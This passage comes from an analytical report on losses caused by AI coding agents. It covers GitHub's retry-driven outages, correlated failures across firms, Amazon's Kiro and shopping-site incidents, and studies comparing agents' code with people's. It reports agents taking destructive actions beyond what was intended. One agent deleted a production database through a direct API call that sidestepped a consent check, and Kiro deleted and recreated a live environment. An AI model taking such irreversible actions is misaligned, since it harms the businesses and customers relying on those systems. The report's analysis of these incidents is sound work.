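**Narrow permissions** limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that can change only a test database can't delete the live one, even if it misunderstands its task. But someone has to choose narrow permissions, and PocketOS had a token with the broadest access because that was the easiest kind to create. Permissions also tend to grow, because a blocked agent is a nuisance and widening its access takes a minute. And some jobs, such as moving a live database, require the broad access that makes accidents expensive.

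Software can instead block particular commands. Prisma, which makes database tools, refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. This works only if the agent uses the tool and the tool detects it, and the PocketOS agent called the provider's API directly. Prisma, which is promoting a new version of its product, considers such checks insufficient and argues for systems in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

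Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse a deletion. In an earlier post on Railway's dashboard, Abdelwahab shows how the software schedules the deletion for a later time. This requires two more days of storage. But it only works if the delay covers every route to deletion and someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours run out on Sunday, before the staff return.

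Delaying the deletion of volumes also doesn't protect data erased inside a volume. In the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education franchise hosted on Railway had run a database command that removes a whole group of tables. It asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the situations were very different because the franchise's volume still existed.

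Separate backups help with both kinds of deletion, if the agent's credentials can't reach them. Railway's point-in-time recovery can restore a database as it was at a chosen moment, and it puts the restored copy in a new service rather than overwriting the original. A firm can then compare the two and keep any good records created after the mistake.

A backup can still fail when a firm needs it, as TV4's apparently did, so firms have to practise restoring them. On Railway, restoring an ordinary volume backup removes any newer backups, so someone who picks the wrong date in a panic could destroy a better copy. Railway keeps its monthly backups for three months, so if an agent corrupts customer addresses and nobody notices for four months, every remaining monthly backup contains the error. Restoring a backup also can't unsend an email or recover a refund that a customer has already spent.

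Spending limits help with losses that don't interrupt any service. The $2,400 bill built up at about $400 a month, so an alert at $50 would have gone off within about four days. The same alert would be useless on a company account that normally spends $20,000 a month, because an extra $400 looks like ordinary variation, so firms need separate budgets for separate projects or agents. A hard limit that switches services off is more reliable because it works even if nobody reads the alerts, but it causes an outage if it switches off a live website on a busy day.

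**Staged release** reduces the number of people a fault can affect. A shop with 100,000 customers can give a new version of its software to 1,000 of them first. If the checkout breaks within an hour, the other 99% never see the fault. The method fails when a fault takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, or when the new version corrupts a database that all customers share.

Staged release also works only when changes ship as a release. A customer service agent changes live records one at a time, so the nearest equivalent is a cap on how many it may change before a person checks them. A cap of 20 refunds an hour limits the loss from a misread policy, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a database with one call.

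## Failures that come from many agents acting at once

When many agents use a shared system, their combined load can raise the failure rate, so multiplying the amount of work by a fixed rate may underestimate the number of failures. A fault in the system, or in the model behind the agents, also affects every firm that uses it at the same time.

### How a busy service fails

A service near its limit slows down much faster than its traffic grows. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average response time is

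response time = 1 ÷ (capacity − demand)

If a single server can handle 1,000 requests a second, the average response takes 2 milliseconds at 500 requests a second, 10 milliseconds at 900 and 100 milliseconds at 990. The 10% increase from 900 to 990 makes responses ten times slower. Real services have many servers, but they also slow down sharply near their limits.

When a program gets no response within a set time, it sends the request again, which engineers call a retry. Retries work well against brief faults such as a lost message, but they make an overload worse. Suppose the same server normally receives 800 requests a second, and a short fault makes all of them time out. If each program makes three attempts, 800 requests become 2,400. The server then spends its time answering requests that have already timed out, so the programs keep retrying and the overload continues after the original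 fault is gone.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this a metastable failure, a temporary failure whose effect outlasts its cause. To end it, engineers have to cut traffic below the limit and then restore it gradually.

Retries also multiply when one service calls another. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer makes up to three attempts, the service at the bottom can receive 27 requests for one click. In simulations reported in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), standard retry policies cut the success rate by a quarter when failures were correlated, while policies that adapted to the load kept it at its normal level. The problem is older than AI agents. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study in which more than half of 22 metastable failures, at 11 organisations, involved retries.

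### The GitHub outage of 17 August 2026

GitHub's outage in August followed this pattern closely. Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), a copy of GitHub's own status reports, gives the sequence in UTC:

1. At 13:28, errors began as traffic at GitHub's Central US data centre reached a new peak. A sidecar, a helper program that carries a service's network traffic, reached the limit on how many requests it could handle at once.
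2. GitHub's software should have added capacity automatically. But the rule for doing so watched the load on the main service and ignored the sidecar's limit.
3. Requests backed up. Four load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, reached their own limits.
4. The overload slowed the system that checks users' identities, which many other services depend on. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, along with about half of some types of download.
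5. Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia and paused the software on the four load balancers. Most services recovered by 16:36.
6. Slow replies had meanwhile triggered a dormant bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, which made it resend requests. Traffic to the service that issues login tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers could not fix the editor on everyone's computer, so they blocked the requests and readmitted them gradually. The token service recovered at 21:02, and the incident ended at 21:15.

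Most services recovered in about three hours, but the token service took over four more. The retries therefore account for much of the incident's 7 hours and 47 minutes, although by the end they affected mainly Copilot. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, points out that retries are meant to make systems more reliable but made this one less so.

GitHub called the outage a capacity failure and said that no code or configuration change had caused it. This is compatible with ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, because someone had set the scaling rule wrongly earlier and the mistake did no visible harm until traffic grew. More traffic can therefore cause failures by exposing old human errors, even without new ones.

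Two more of GitHub's five August incidents were capacity failures. On 6 August, a routine deployment briefly took some servers out of use, and the remaining ones could not handle the load. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On 26 August, a burst of activity overwhelmed a database already near its limit. GitHub admitted that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions, its service for running automated tests and deployments.

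### How much of the traffic comes from agents

GitHub's monthly commits roughly doubled between April and August. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) named the rapid growth of agent-based development since December 2025 as the main driver of demand. It began planning to increase capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February it had decided it needed to design for a thirtyfold increase. GitHub has an interest in blaming demand for its outages, but it raised its target months before August, and a company is unlikely to plan expensive hardware for demand it doesn't expect.

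Agents account for much less of the growth in direct measurements. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), public commits rose from 27.7 million in a week of September 2025 to 57.8 million in a week of March 2026. Commits marked as Claude Code's rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million, and this rise made up 8% of the total increase. All AI coding tools accounted for about 5% of public commits in the March week.

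These figures are minimums, because agents can work without leaving a marker. The other 92% of the increase could come from unmarked agents, from older kinds of automation or from people. The March figures also predate most of the growth at issue. By September, agents had drafted over 40% of new pull requests.

Commits are also a rough measure of load. One pull request can involve a dozen systems, including search, notifications, permissions and several databases, and each new version of the code may set off automated tests. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in April that Actions had run for 2.1 billion minutes so far that week, compared with 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

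Even the commit totals conflict. Daigle and GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* puts the 2025 total at about a billion, while WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* gives a number five times as large. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* cites 7.4 billion commits a month after sixfold growth in a year. That implies about 1.2 billion a month a year earlier, more than GitHub's total for all of 2025. These totals can't all measure the same thing. The rise since April, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month, is more trustworthy because both numbers come from one statement by GitHub.

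Agents therefore probably caused much of the growth, but nobody has published a breakdown of the traffic on 17 August. Scraping attacks, in which programs download content in bulk, also hindered the recovery that day. *GitHub reliability and scalability* mentions another explanation, that GitHub has lost its best engineers under Microsoft's ownership and has problems with Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It says this may be partly true but considers rising demand a more obvious explanation.

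Two smaller incidents involved agents more clearly. On 9 February 2026, a surge in requests to GitHub's coding agent exceeded an internal limit, and 154,000 users saw errors (*Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent*, 2026). The next day, agent turns failed for about half of the VS Code users running Claude Opus 4.6 through Copilot because GitHub had set the model's limits below demand (*Incident with Copilot*, 2026). Both incidents mainly affected people using agents, whereas the August outage also stopped the work of people who used none.

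### Should a sound system have coped?

*GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a reply to GitHub from Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about Google's protections against overload nearly a decade ago. Forero Cuervo argues that some part of a large system will always be short of capacity, so a shortage is a poor explanation for a collapse. In his view, a well-designed system rejects the least important requests first, tells senders to slow down instead of retrying, and stops one customer's excess requests from affecting other customers.

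He is right that GitHub could have limited the damage. But as long as demand is 20% above capacity, even a perfect system has to refuse one request in six. Good design makes an overload much less harmful because the system can refuse an agent's overnight tidying of old code, let an urgent repair through, and recover as soon as the peak passes.

GitHub has accepted much of this criticism. In June, it was using 5% of its production traffic to test software that drops low-priority database queries. During the August incidents, engineers used similar protections at the edge of its network. But the database that failed on 26 August had no automatic way to reduce incoming work, so engineers had to limit it by hand, and they first set the limits too high to protect the database fully.

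### Whether capacity catches up

If GitHub adds capacity faster than agents add traffic, overload should be temporary. The number of incidents in its monthly reports fell from eight in July to five in August and two in September, then rose to eight again in October. The counts below come from GitHub and its later monthly reports.

| Month | Incidents in 2025 | Incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May | 3 | 9 |
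| June | 3 | 6 |
| July | 1 | 8 |
| August | 3 | 5 |
| September | 3 | 2 |
| October | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 38 |

As of early December, GitHub's latest report covered October. Over the six months, incidents were 2.2 times as common as a year earlier. Merged pull requests grew fourfold over the year, according to Tom's Hardware, so incidents per merged pull request fell by roughly 45%.

The counts include every kind of incident and treat short and long disruptions the same. August had five incidents, fewer than July, but they lasted 33 hours in total. The counts also vary by source: CyberInsider lists 26 incidents for July, while the monthly report lists eight.

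GitHub has added a lot of hardware, with 3 million processor cores by August and 4 million by October. But capacity has to be in the right place. Suppose three data centres share the load equally and one fails. If each was running at 60% of its limit, the other two rise to 90% and can carry the load, but if each was at 70%, they rise to 105% and may fail as well.

Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes a similar case. A partial network failure at GitHub's cloud provider left database calls hanging, and the waiting calls used up the memory of the service that assigns Actions jobs. Jobs then shifted to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity for them and began failing too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines did not start within five minutes. More spare capacity in the second region might have contained the outage, although traffic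 growth did not cause the original network fault.

Spare capacity can also run out quickly. In August, GitHub moved a third of the jobs off one overloaded group of Actions servers, which cut the peak processor use of its cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that this would leave enough capacity for three months. If the load on those servers grew as fast as commits did between April and August, about 20% a month, the cache would reach its limit in a little over five weeks.

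### The same fault in many firms

Adding capacity doesn't help if the shared service is faulty. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any month. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per month, whether the firms' risks are independent or all of them depend on one model whose fault would hit everyone.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
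| Expected failures a month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

If all the firms' failures have a shared cause, there is a 30% chance that ten years pass without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Partial sharing is also dangerous, because if half of each firm's risk comes from the shared model, the chance that all 100 fail in a given month is still about 1 in 200. Insurers worry about this because all the claims would arrive together.

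The expected loss is the same in both columns only if a failure costs a firm the same amount whether or not other firms fail at the same time. PocketOS recovered its database in half an hour once its founder was in contact with Railway's chief executive, who could not have helped thousands of customers this way on the same weekend. If a failure costs a firm $20,000 when it happens alone but $50,000 when all 100 firms need help at once, sharing raises the expected monthly loss from $20,000 to $50,000. Sometimes sharing saves money instead, because one repair by the provider can fix the problem for everyone.

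In several recent cases, shared models failed, mostly by becoming unavailable. On 27 August 2026, a provider's fault made more than half of Copilot's requests to the Kimi K3 model fail. Customers on other models noticed nothing, and Copilot's automatic setting sent requests to other models. On 28 October, trouble at outside model providers degraded six Copilot models at once for about 75 minutes, according to Pingoru's *GitHub Enterprise Cloud EU Outage History*. A firm that had chosen two of those six for safety would have had trouble with both. If everyone switches to the same alternative, it may be overloaded in turn, as the healthy region was on 5 October.

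The largest example of a shared cause involved no AI agents. In October 2025, two copies of an automated program at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and left a database service without a working network address. The fault spread through 141 Amazon services, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

A faulty model update that makes agents work wrongly at many firms could do damage for longer than an outage, which is easier to notice. There is little public evidence of such a case. The closest parallel is a fault in GitHub's merge queue, a tool that merges approved pull requests in order. On 23 April 2026, GitHub found that the tool was undoing changes that teams had already merged. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub still had every commit but could not safely repair all of the repositories automatically. The VS Code bug of 17 August is also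 relevant because many copies of one program misbehaved at once.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, so one part affects the next before anyone can step in. Perrow developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He also warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves.

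Much of this applies to GitHub. Few people would have predicted that an overloaded sidecar would set off a bug in a code editor, and the failure spread within minutes. GitHub's repair work after an outage on 5 May 2026 introduced the configuration fault that caused another outage the next day. Agents could tighten the coupling further because they work through the night and respond in seconds, leaving people less time to notice that something is wrong.

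Perrow's critics doubt that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied two such systems, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents. They credited training, backups and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that Perrow's theory explains only a small share of accidents. The GitHub outage partly supports the critics, because engineers had known for years how to limit retries and reject excess traffic.

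Perrow's theory also can't predict how often accidents will happen, which matters most for expected loss. It is more useful for deciding what to change. GitHub's plan to isolate its critical services would loosen the coupling, so a fault in one would stop fewer of the others. Hochstein adds that companies put too much effort into preventing a repeat of the last incident, and should also practise dealing with incidents unlike any they have seen. Being able to block one type of request quickly helped GitHub in August, when it hit a bug nobody had foreseen.

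### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

Agents might also cause outages by doing useful work faster than people can deal with it. AI models have found thousands of security flaws in software, and each one needs a patch, a small change that fixes it. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, 1,000 patches cause one outage on average. If the number of patches triples and rushed testing doubles the risk of each, the average rises to six.

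Some officials and experts suspect that this happened in November. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several large failures within a week. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, which left 450 million users without their inboxes. A network failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. United Airlines pilots lost access to several applications for half an hour. A classified network at the National Security Agency also failed.

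The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and said the authorities believed the cause was companies patching flaws on a much larger scale than before. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, said firms were under pressure to release fixes without fully understanding their effects. He has a commercial interest in more testing, but his explanation is plausible.

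The causes the organisations gave offer less support for Clayton's explanation. The aviation agency had a router problem, which may not have involved a patch. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software. One had gone unnoticed for three months, so that week's rush did not cause it, though an earlier patch could have introduced it. The other appeared the day before the outage, which fits a hurried update but also many other kinds of change. Clayton's explanation is a reasonable hypothesis but has little public evidence. Testing it would require the companies to disclose whether each faulty change was a security patch, and whether an AI model had found the flaw that the patch was meant to fix.

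## When an agent counts as the cause, and how it compares with a person

After an outage, people often argue about whether an AI agent or a person caused it. They may be answering three different questions:

- **Cause:** would the incident have happened as it did without the agent?
- **Prevention:** who could have stopped it, and how easily?
- **Blame:** who failed to do something they should have done?

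Suppose a manager at a wholesaler tells an employee not to give an agent the main database password. The employee shares it anyway to save time, and the agent, which was supposed to merge duplicate customer records, deletes 4,000 genuine ones. The agent caused the loss, because an employee merging the records by hand would have kept the genuine ones. The employee could have prevented it by following the instruction, and the manager could have prevented it by creating a password with less access. Most people would blame the employee, but the loss can be the result of human error and still be caused by an agent.

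Causes also don't each account for a separate share of a loss. This loss required both the agent's deletion and the powerful password, so removing either would have avoided it. A company that sorts its incidents by cause should list this one under both. Whether the agent was a cause determines if an incident belongs in the expected loss from agents, while knowing what would have prevented the incident helps reduce that loss. Blame matters for discipline and partly for who pays, though the law has its own tests.

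### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer in one of its two regions in mainland China. Customers use the tool to track their cloud spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on the outage, based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The agent had the same permissions as its operator and did not need the approval from a second person that Amazon normally requires.

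Amazon conceded that the outage happened, that AI tools were involved, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its February 2026 statement, it blamed user error rather than AI. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

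The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

Amazon's argument is strongest on prevention. A role that lets one engineer delete a customer-facing environment without approval is dangerous whoever uses it. Fixing the role also protects against faulty scripts and tired employees, which banning Kiro would not have done. Amazon also had far larger outages without agents. In December 2021, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off failures that reached Disney's theme parks and Netflix (Fortune, 2021). PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more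 human oversight over AI code* points out that AI coding tools didn't cause the big AWS outage of October 2025 either.

The critics have the better argument on cause, because the test is whether the outage would have happened without the agent, not whether another tool could have caused it. An engineer fixing the same problem by hand might have changed one setting instead of deleting the whole environment. Suppose that, with this role's permissions, engineers working by hand destroy an environment once in 10,000 jobs and agents do so once in 2,000. Amazon's statement that any tool could have caused the outage would still be true, but giving the jobs to agents would make such outages five times as common.

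Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is the right comparison, and Amazon could support its claim by publishing outages per change with and without agents. Its other defence, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, is weaker, because only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's experiment refused when an agent asked for permission to run a dangerous command.

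After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the claim of user error, but a company might well make the same change after finding only a human mistake with permissions.

If the Financial Times' account is right, the agent caused this incident under the definition used here, because it chose the deletion. People could still have prevented it easily, and those who set up the role and let the agent work without a second approval are to blame.

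### The shopping site outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest she describes, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times reports in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note for the meeting described a trend of incidents with a high blast radius and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards. Roytburg writes that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

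Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

An internal Amazon review apparently reached a different conclusion. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* (2026) quotes a Business Insider report about 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times in their carts and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. The review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. This is probably the same incident as the one with the bad advice, since Amazon acknowledges only one incident that involved AI.

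Whether the advice caused the incident depends on what the engineer would have done without it. He might have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake, in which case the AI tool made no difference. Or he might have noticed the page was old, or asked a colleague. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the page did not state the advice outright, which would make the tool's contribution larger. The definition used here also requires the tool to be an agent rather than a chatbot. Roytburg quotes Amazon as calling it "an agent", while the published statement calls it "an AI tool". An agent therefore probably caused the incident, but the case is less clear than Kiro's.

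An agent can cause an incident through bad advice as well as bad code, so Amazon's statement that none of the incidents involved AI-written code doesn't rule out an agent as a cause. The statement also covers outages from only about one week, whereas the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes contributed to several earlier incidents.

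The size of the losses supports Amazon's view that AI was a minor part of its trouble that week. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to a software deployment. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, AllMind AI's machine-written summary of the Business Insider report, puts the orders lost that day at about 6.3 million. If that figure is right, the incident linked to Q accounted for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. The figure needs confirmation from a better source, but a large failure without AI-written code would be consistent with Amazon's history.

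### What changed in Amazon's approval rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that they do not need this approval, and said in its own statement that it had not introduced any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

But Amazon did tighten its rules. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them to 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. As reported, the rule covered changes to these systems whether or not AI helped make them. Amazon could therefore deny having a special rule for AI while requiring more approval for much of the work its engineers do with AI.

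A general rule also fits the faults that Amazon's managers found, because those faults would let through a person's mistake as easily as an agent's. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some failures happened because a requirement for two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed. In others, the software that distributes updates lacked suitable safeguards, so a bad change spread widely.

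In October 2026, Amazon also revised its guidelines for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. That could reduce the pressure to use an agent for a job that doesn't suit it.

### What a fair comparison requires

The net effect of agents is the difference between their failures and those of whoever would otherwise do the work. For some jobs that would be an ordinary script, which can fail too, as Amazon's 2021 outage showed. A fair comparison needs three things to be equal:

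- **Tasks.** If people keep the hardest work for themselves, they will seem less reliable than they are.
- **Permissions.** A group with more access will do more damage with the same mistakes.
- **Review.** A group whose work gets less checking will release more of its mistakes.

Differences in tasks can reverse the result. In this invented example, agents fail more often than people at both easy and hard tasks, but less than half as often overall:

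| Tasks | Agents' failures | People's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 900 (2%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Hard | 12 of 100 (12%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) |

The best way to compare agents with people would be to divide tasks between them at random. In the available comparisons, researchers instead use work that people had already divided up and try to correct for the differences.

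Reviews differ too, though perhaps less than one would expect. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, 8% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed only by people, compared with 25% of the human ones. Including pull requests reviewed by both people and AI, people took part in reviewing 42% of the agents' and 47% of the human ones. That gap is small, but about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent.

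### Reverts of agent and human changes

A revert undoes a merged change. Reverts are a useful sign of failure, but developers also revert working code they no longer want and fix many faults without reverting.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the largest set of revert rates by agent, based on merged pull requests followed for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code ranged from 10.5% to 12.5%, too close to the human rate to show a difference.

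The agents' pooled revert rate is misleading because three-quarters of their pull requests came from Codex. The pooled rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex it rises to 13%, slightly above the human rate. A firm deciding whether to use an agent should therefore look at that agent's own rate.

Kraishan took the human pull requests from repositories that also had agent ones, and from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. But the revert rates cover more than 23,000 agent pull requests, and only 9,750 of the study's agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones. So the comparison is not strictly between changes to the same projects. Kraishan also acknowledges that users choose which tasks to give each agent, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks.

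The 11.5% seems high, possibly because of Kraishan's method. Kraishan looked for revert messages in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so a revert of somebody else's change to that file could also count. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted commits instead in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* and found human revert rates of only 0.9% to 1.6%. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits in the same projects, but reverted commits by OpenHands, another coding agent, 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands may do worse because people use it more in new projects, where experiments are common.

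### Bug fixes and breaking changes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. Later commits changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agent-written lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference in reverts.

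This study has better controls than Kraishan's because it compares code within the same repository and adjusts for the role of each file, such as source code or documentation. That removes some differences between tasks, but edits to the same file can still range from trivial to very difficult. Some of the "human" code was probably written by undetected AI, which Xia and Miller note may make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

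A later study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), casts some doubt on the 49%. It repeated five published methods on the same 854,139 lines of code, and changing a single measurement choice changed each result. For Xia and Miller's method, the result on corrective changes depended on how the researchers identified bug fixes. Rules that look for keywords in commit messages matched human judgments poorly, whereas language models matched them about as well as two people's judgments matched each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model only for ambiguous commits, although their classifier closely matched one author's labels on 100 commits.

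A simpler comparison favours agents. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) finds that 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's contain potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working. Such changes affected 11% of agents' pull requests and 21% of people's.

Khosravani and Mockus also found that human bug fixes came right after agents' commits to the same file less often than agents' share of all commits would predict. For Claude Code, this happened a third as often as expected by chance. But the measure counts only fixes made by people, and agents made nearly half the bug fixes to agents' code in Xia and Miller's data. If agents often repair their own faults, the measure misses many of those faults.

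### Evidence from Google

Most of these studies use public repositories, but *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.52 million code changes inside a large technology company. The researchers, who work at Google, recorded whether AI or a person produced each piece of code at the time it was written. They compared changes of similar size from the same month and the same part of the organisation, and separated new code from edits to old code where possible.

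AI-generated code in C++, a language common in systems that need to run fast, had more problems such as needless copying of data and took more effort to review. If that effort removed faults before release, a firm that reviews less thoroughly might have more failures from similar code. The study doesn't separate code written by agents from code written with autocomplete.

Comparing agents' changes with human changes of similar size can also hide some of the harm. If an agent writes 500 lines for a job that a person would do in 50, the study compares its work with people's 500-line changes, which are probably riskier than the 50-line change a person would have made. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, though some of this gap may be because Claude Code was used for larger tasks.

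Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated code was associated with a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources. This is another cost that a count of failures would leave out. For a large company, it could exceed the cost of many small incidents, even if every program worked.

For code that goes through review, the studies don't show that agents in general fail much more or much less often than people. This is only limited reassurance where agents add work instead of replacing it. None of the studies measures difficulty directly, and several rely on agents from 2025. They also provide little evidence about agents that act directly on production systems, as the one at PocketOS did. Comparing those agents with people would require counting the risky operations each carried out safely, as well as the databases each deleted.

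### Agents that prevent or shorten incidents

Agents can also reduce losses by finding faults early or helping people respond faster. The team that runs Kiro uses an agent to investigate its production alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when responses from a model were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, but the engineer on call still had to decide what to do.

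In another case, the agent traced 96.5% of a model's errors to two of the isolated groups of servers that handled its requests, which led to the discovery of a hidden bug in other software. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done this too, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. Kiro, by contrast, had its operator's permissions in December 2025. The same product can therefore help during an outage or cause one, depending partly on what its owner allows it to change.

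There was no comparison group of similar alarms handled without the agent, so the 13 minutes are not a measured saving. Even much faster diagnosis may shorten an outage only slightly. If an outage lasts three hours and diagnosis takes 45 minutes, cutting diagnosis to 15 minutes shortens the outage by a sixth. The agent could also lengthen an outage, since a confident but wrong diagnosis would send engineers to repair the wrong system.

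AI may be more valuable for finding faults that people rarely notice. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents an AWS technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check how a program behaves. The technique is meant to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software that advanced models miss on their own. A bug that affects one request in a million appears about ten times a day on a service that handles 10 million daily requests. But the number of bugs found doesn't show how many incidents a firm has avoided, because some bugs would never have done damage.

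Agents already do a lot of repair work. Khosravani and Mockus classed 55% of Claude Code's commits as bug fixes, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective were about 9% higher. People should eventually have fewer faults to fix if agents are mainly clearing up old ones, so this could mean that agents add more faults than they remove. It could also mean that people give new features to agents and spend more of their own time on repairs, which could raise the share of corrective commits without any increase in faults.

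## What incident counts, surveys and engineering data show about the trend

The evidence on whether agents' failures are becoming more common comes from public incident records, surveys of firms, and data from the software that engineering teams use. Most of the publishers sell products or services that address the problem, and much of the data covers AI-assisted code in general, including code that people wrote with autocomplete.

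### Public incident databases

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases in news coverage and uses software to summarize them. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, relies more on people, who submit articles that its editors file as reports under numbered incidents. Neither organization sells protection against agents, but both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

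PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), an article about the PocketOS deletion, is report 7167 in the AI Incident Database, filed under incident 1469. If the numbering has few gaps, the database holds about five reports per incident, so counting reports as incidents would make the total about five times too high. Both numbers include more than agent failures, because the database also covers incidents involving self-driving cars, faked images and other uses of AI.

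### Cyera's 188 cases

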